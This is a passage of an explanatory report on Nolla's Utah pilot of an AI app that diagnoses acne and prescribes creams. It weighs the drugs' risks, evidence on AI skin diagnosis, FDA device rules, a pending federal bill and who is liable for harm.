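None of the October reports names the eight drugs on the AI's list, though Nolla's safety protocol presumably does. Without the names, readers can't confirm or refute Wenus's claim, reported by TechSpot, that the drugs' adverse effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. They can still compare the claim with the drugs that doctors normally use.

For mild to moderate acne, these are mainly retinoids (relatives of vitamin A), antibiotics and benzoyl peroxide, which kills bacteria on the skin. Wenus is right about their most common side effects. But several standard topical drugs have official warnings that go further:

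- The US label for Tazorac, a brand of the retinoid tazarotene, lists pregnancy as a reason not to use it.
- Labels for topical clindamycin, an antibiotic, warn of colitis, a potentially serious inflammation of the bowel.
- The label for dapsone gel warns of methemoglobinemia, a blood disorder that reduces the supply of oxygen to the body.
- In 2014 the FDA warned of rare but severe allergic reactions to nonprescription acne products containing benzoyl peroxide or salicylic acid.

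Wenus's statement could be literally true only if Nolla had left all of these off its list. That seems unlikely, because benzoyl peroxide and clindamycin are among the most widely used acne treatments. The claim probably describes what most patients will experience but is overstated because it doesn't account for every known risk.

The rare risks are manageable if the app includes the right screening questions. A clinician would ask about pregnancy before prescribing a retinoid, and about past bowel disease before prescribing clindamycin. Pregnancy is especially important to ask about because adult acne is more common in women. About a quarter of women in their 40s report having it, compared with about one in eight men. Press accounts mention questions about basic health information and family history but don't reproduce the questionnaire.

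Leaving out isotretinoin removes the largest danger. The drug's serious risks include birth defects, depression and other mood disorders, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Rolls Back Some Requirements for Isotretinoin-Containing Treatments for Acne*. The United States has a safety program, iPLEDGE, to prevent patients from taking it during pregnancy, and no topical acne drug needs a comparable program.

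The best evidence for Nolla's description of its treatments as low risk is an FDA decision. The agency has moved a gel that combines benzoyl peroxide with the retinoid adapalene from prescription to over-the-counter sale for people aged 12 and older, according to HCN's *FDA Approves OTC Switch for Galderma's Differin Epiduo Acne Gel*. Customers can now diagnose their own acne and buy the gel without speaking to anyone. HCN noted that patients still need advice on irritation, sun sensitivity and correct use, which an app could give. But the decision also weakens the case for the pilot, because people with mild acne can get an effective drug combination without a prescription.

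### Can software recognize acne in a photograph?

Photographs can contain enough information to grade acne. A JAMA Dermatology study compared dermatologists' ratings of patients' smartphone photos with in-person ratings and found strong or excellent agreement across several measures. Dermatology Times' title, *Technology proves better than human eye in acne assessment*, is misleading because dermatologists judged the photos. The study supports Nolla's use of phone images, but it doesn't show that software can read them as well as a specialist. It also didn't test whether doctors could distinguish acne from other diseases.

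Research on general-purpose chatbots has addressed that second problem, with mixed results. Semmelweis University's *ChatGPT diagnoses most common skin conditions with nearly 100% accuracy* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o identified every case of rosacea and correctly ruled it out in 98% of other cases. But it identified the right subtype in only 55% of acne cases and 50% of rosacea cases. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 offered a diagnosis in only 21% of cases, too few for the researchers to analyze its results further.

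Both models are now old, and current ones are much more capable, so the weak subtype results may no longer apply. The large difference between two well-known systems on the same task is more relevant to Nolla, because it means a good score for one product is little evidence about another. The subtype results also matter for treatment, because blackheads and inflamed pimples often need different creams.

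A February 2026 review of several such studies, the National Rosacea Society's *AI for Rosacea Diagnosis Shows Both Promise and Shortcomings*, found that results varied. Some researchers used photographs from online dermatology databases, some photographed patients in clinics, and others copied written descriptions from internet forums. The AI models did best when symptoms were clear and visually distinct, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Artificial Intelligence Rosacea Diagnosis Shows Both Promise*, which also reported concerns about bias by skin color. Database pictures are often textbook examples of a disease, whereas Nolla's patients scan their own faces at home, and some will have two conditions at once.

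Human clinicians also mistake rosacea for acne. The dermatologist Anjali Mahto told Refinery29 that she had seen a handful of patients whom online services had treated for acne when they had rosacea. Some had received high-strength tretinoin, another retinoid, and suffered side effects. Mahto said the bumps look similar and are easy to confuse in pictures. A dermatologist wrote in Dermatology Times (2025) that complications from telehealth prescriptions and products promoted on social media were a weekly, if not daily, occurrence. One example was a college student who developed eyelid eczema after getting tretinoin online.

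These accounts show that the danger is real but not how common it is. Dermatologists see patients whose online treatment went wrong but rarely those it helped. The cases also came from services where humans prescribed, so the pilot could be safer than ordinary online acne care even if it makes some of the same mistakes. Testing that would require having Nolla's software and a group of telehealth clinicians assess the same patients. Neither the company nor the state has announced such a comparison.

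### The risk of going without treatment

Untreated acne can leave permanent scars, and many adults who have it report stigma and a lower quality of life. Dermatologists evaluate only 28% of reported skin conditions worldwide, according to Managed Healthcare Executive, which listed long waits, distance and cost among the obstacles to care. Family doctors handle many skin problems and some clear up without help, so the other 72% don't all go untreated. The figure also covers every skin disease, so it doesn't measure how many adults in Utah have acne that a cream would fix.

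For someone with mild acne who would otherwise leave it untreated, the app is probably worth the risk. The likely harms are dry skin and a wasted month or two, and the likely benefit is clearer skin. The weekly check-ins could increase that benefit, because many people with acne don't use their creams as directed. The benefit is smaller for someone who could buy a similar gel at a pharmacy, and smaller still for someone who already has a telehealth clinician. That patient would save some money and perhaps a day's wait, but lose a human check on the diagnosis.

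The balance of benefit and risk is worst for patients who don't have acne. Without the app, they might eventually see a doctor because the rash wouldn't go away, but a diagnosis and prescription from the app give them a reason to wait. If they have rosacea, the delay is likely to mean some months of discomfort. It could be much more serious if they have a skin cancer that looks like a stubborn pimple, though this should be rare among adults seeking acne treatment.

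## Does Utah's permission settle the legal questions?

Utah's permission doesn't settle the legal questions. The state can relax its own rules on who may practice medicine, but it can't suspend federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have authority over Nolla's software as a medical device. Courts also haven't decided who is responsible when an AI's prescription harms someone, although Nolla's contract with the state bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability.

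### States regulate doctors, the FDA regulates devices

Each state decides who may practice medicine there, while the FDA regulates medical devices sold nationwide, which can include software. A system that examines patients and prescribes drugs could fall under both authorities because it does a doctor's work and is also a commercial product for treating disease.

Utah's AI office doesn't claim that its permission settles questions of federal law. *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) quotes the office's director, Zach Boyd, as saying that the sandbox "has no bearing on the applicability of federal laws, including FDA regulation". Boyd was discussing Doctronic's renewal pilot, but Nolla's is part of the same program.

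Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes the company responsible for federal compliance. Except where the state has granted relief, Nolla must obtain any federal, state or local permits its plan requires and show them to the office on request. That would include FDA clearance if the software needs it.

### Gerke's questions about Nolla

Sara Gerke, the University of Illinois law professor, set out the federal questions in ASCO AI in Oncology. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review and had the agency's permission before the pilot began. She also asked whether an AI may prescribe an acne cream or only a licensed human physician may. Gerke did not accuse Nolla of breaking the law, but she told Payne there was a "high likelihood" that Doctronic and Utah had not complied with the federal Food, Drug, and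 Cosmetic Act.

Nolla's app is probably a medical device. Rachel Sher, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told Payne that the FDA treats an AI as a device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Nolla Derm decides whether a patient has treatable acne and which drug to use. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, as Bressman noted, but the exemption covers only tools that help a health professional who can check the reasoning, and it excludes software that analyzes medical images. Nolla's software analyzes face scans, so it would probably fall outside the exemption even in stage one, when two physicians approve every prescription.

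Utah's permission doesn't settle whether the app needed FDA review before launch. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and companies can sell most devices in the lowest class without review. The agency can also choose not to enforce its rules against a type of product. The low risk of acne creams helps Nolla's case on both points. But Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), which welcomed lighter rules for fitness wearables, listed several conditions for getting them, including that the product not diagnose disease.

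UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, is a useful precedent. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a language model talks to the patient, while a fixed algorithm adjusts insulin doses under a plan from the patient's doctor. Nolla's software also has a fixed set of options, so the FDA could conceivably clear something like it. The important difference is that UpDoc's patients already have a diagnosis and a doctor's plan.

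Gerke's last question is about the prescription itself. Federal law treats a prescription drug as misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a prescription from a licensed practitioner. Gerke and two co-authors raised this problem about Doctronic in the New England Journal of Medicine, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Utah answers that a human physician is the official prescriber. This is convincing in stage one, when physicians make the final decision. From stage two, the pharmacy may fill the prescription before the named physician has seen the case, and a court might not accept that the physician prescribed anything.

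The answer matters to pharmacies because they dispense the drugs. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* asked whether an AI renewal issued in Utah would be valid at a pharmacy in a state that doesn't recognize AI prescribing. A Nolla patient who tried to fill a prescription while traveling outside Utah would face the same uncertainty.

### The case for leaving it to the states

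The Associated Press (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The argument has some force because choosing a drug is a central part of medical practice, and states already decide whether nurse practitioners and other clinicians may do it. On this view, a state that can extend prescribing to another profession can also extend it to software. Even Bressman, who criticized Utah's approach, thinks generative AI resembles a practitioner more than a traditional device and would prefer to license it.

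Christopher Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, called the choice between the two categories "fallacious" and told Payne that a product can practice medicine and still be a medical device. His argument is the better one on the device question, because federal law protects a practitioner's freedom to use a device on patients only if the device is legally on the market. The states' case is stronger on who may prescribe, because the federal rule requires a licensed practitioner and states issue the licenses.

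Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, said the agency might defer to Utah, as it had with medical marijuana, or might later require the technology to comply, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Deference would let the pilot continue but wouldn't make it lawful, and a later administration could reverse it. Patients couldn't enforce the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act themselves, because it gives them no right to sue under it.

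Quarles also saw a possible conflict with a December 2025 executive order that favors uniform national AI rules over differing state rules. This looks like a smaller threat to Nolla, because Payne described the order as aimed at state laws that are "cumbersome" to AI innovation, and Utah's sandbox removes requirements.

### What the FDA has said

In January the FDA declined to comment on Doctronic's pilot, saying the issue was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review, which cited Politico. In May it declined to tell Payne whether AI doctor chatbots fall under federal regulation. In July a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the FDA had not authorized any AI chatbots. That seems to conflict with UpDoc's clearance, unless the agency doesn't count an app as an AI chatbot when a fixed algorithm makes its dosing decisions.

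The FDA's most detailed statement is a discussion paper of 18 August on devices that use generative AI. The paper gives prescribing medication as an example of an "action-taking" device function, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Under the paper's approach, risk would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. For example, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would be less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

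The FDA is now discussing autonomous prescribing as something a medical device might do, which is a clear change from January. On the paper's scales, Nolla's software would be fully autonomous from stage two, but the harm from a wrong cream would usually be limited. The strep example only partly matches Nolla's case because it assumes a confirmed diagnosis, while Nolla's software has to make its own.

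The paper also considers tests that resemble Utah's stages. Clinicians could judge the software's output on real cases before authorization and review samples of its work afterward. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring later, which would suit a company like Nolla. But the agency would still have to authorize the device first, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency wants the people judging test results to be independent of the company. Nolla has promised that physicians will review the software's work, but not that those physicians will be independent.

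The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not binding. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The paper also may not cover Nolla's app, because a system that only selects from approved treatments might not use generative AI. In that case, the FDA's existing rules for medical software would apply.

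A formal FDA policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The comment period ended on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of responses. The FDA's leadership is also changing. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that Sara Brenner is the new acting commissioner. She follows Kyle Diamantas, who had held the post only since May and whose resignation took effect on 4 December.

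The FDA has made no known public comment on Nolla's pilot. Nolla doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it has FDA clearance, has asked for it or believes it needs none. The two could have talked privately, so the lack of public statements doesn't show that Nolla ignored the question.

### The bill that would let AI prescribe

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act, H.R. 238, on 7 January 2025. The bill would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber under federal law if the state authorized it to prescribe and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized it (Office of Rep. David Schweikert, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025).

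The bill has not become law. Its last recorded action was its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day it was introduced, and it had no cosponsors in April 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*. It will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Bressman argued that the bill's existence suggests AI prescribing is at least legally unsettled without it. That is reasonable, but a stalled bill is weak evidence of what existing law means. The bill's stated purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify to prescribe, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), so a supporter could argue that existing law already allows it.

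Even if the bill passed, Nolla would still need the FDA's permission. The bill also requires a state to authorize the technology itself, and Utah's agreement might not do that, because the state treats a human physician as the prescriber.

### Who answers for harm?

Nolla's contract bars the company from disclaiming or limiting its liability in user agreements for "physical, medical, or legal harm" from the AI's outputs. Nolla also had to submit its terms to the state for review before launch. Users and third parties who suffer physical harm keep the right to seek any remedy available under laws the contract doesn't waive.

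The second protection doesn't apply to matters covered by the relief in Schedule A, so a patient might be unable to base a claim on a licensing rule that Utah has waived. It also leaves out the Division of Professional Licensing, the agency that would normally act against unlicensed practice. Because the clause mentions only physical harm, it offers no specific assurance to someone whose facial photographs leak, though it doesn't take away that person's existing rights.

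Neither provision makes Nolla automatically liable. A patient would still have to show that someone was legally at fault and that the fault caused the injury. If a misdiagnosed patient in stage three sued the company, a court would have to decide whether to judge the software by the standards for medical care or by those for defective products.

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. Discussing Doctronic in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, said it was unclear whether an AI company would be responsible in the same way. She said courts had not settled the question, mainly because hardly anyone had brought them such a case.

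Nolla's contract therefore leaves lawsuits possible but doesn't determine who would win them. Insurance also matters, because a young company may be unable to pay a judgment on its own. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Nolla's contract requires the company to have the financial resources to use its technology responsibly.

Mello thought most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot were low risk, but she warned that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use. Nolla already hopes to add birth control and treatment for infections, and a mistake with those could cause more serious injuries than an unsuitable acne cream.

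### How much did the coverage tell readers?

ASCO AI in Oncology gave the clearest account of the federal questions by quoting Gerke at length. But its opening sentence said that Nolla had "received regulatory approval" without naming the regulator, so some readers could have assumed it was the FDA. The article included no answer from Nolla to Gerke's questions.

The headlines and summaries from Bruce, Sunil, ABC News and Vohnoutka focus on Utah's permission, the AI or the role of doctors, and none mentions federal law or liability. Readers who had followed the news about Doctronic were better prepared, because Marketplace had covered liability in June and the Associated Press had explained the split between state and federal authority in July. ABC News reported Nolla's statement about a state regulator's authorization, but the statement doesn't mention that a federal regulator might also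 have authority.
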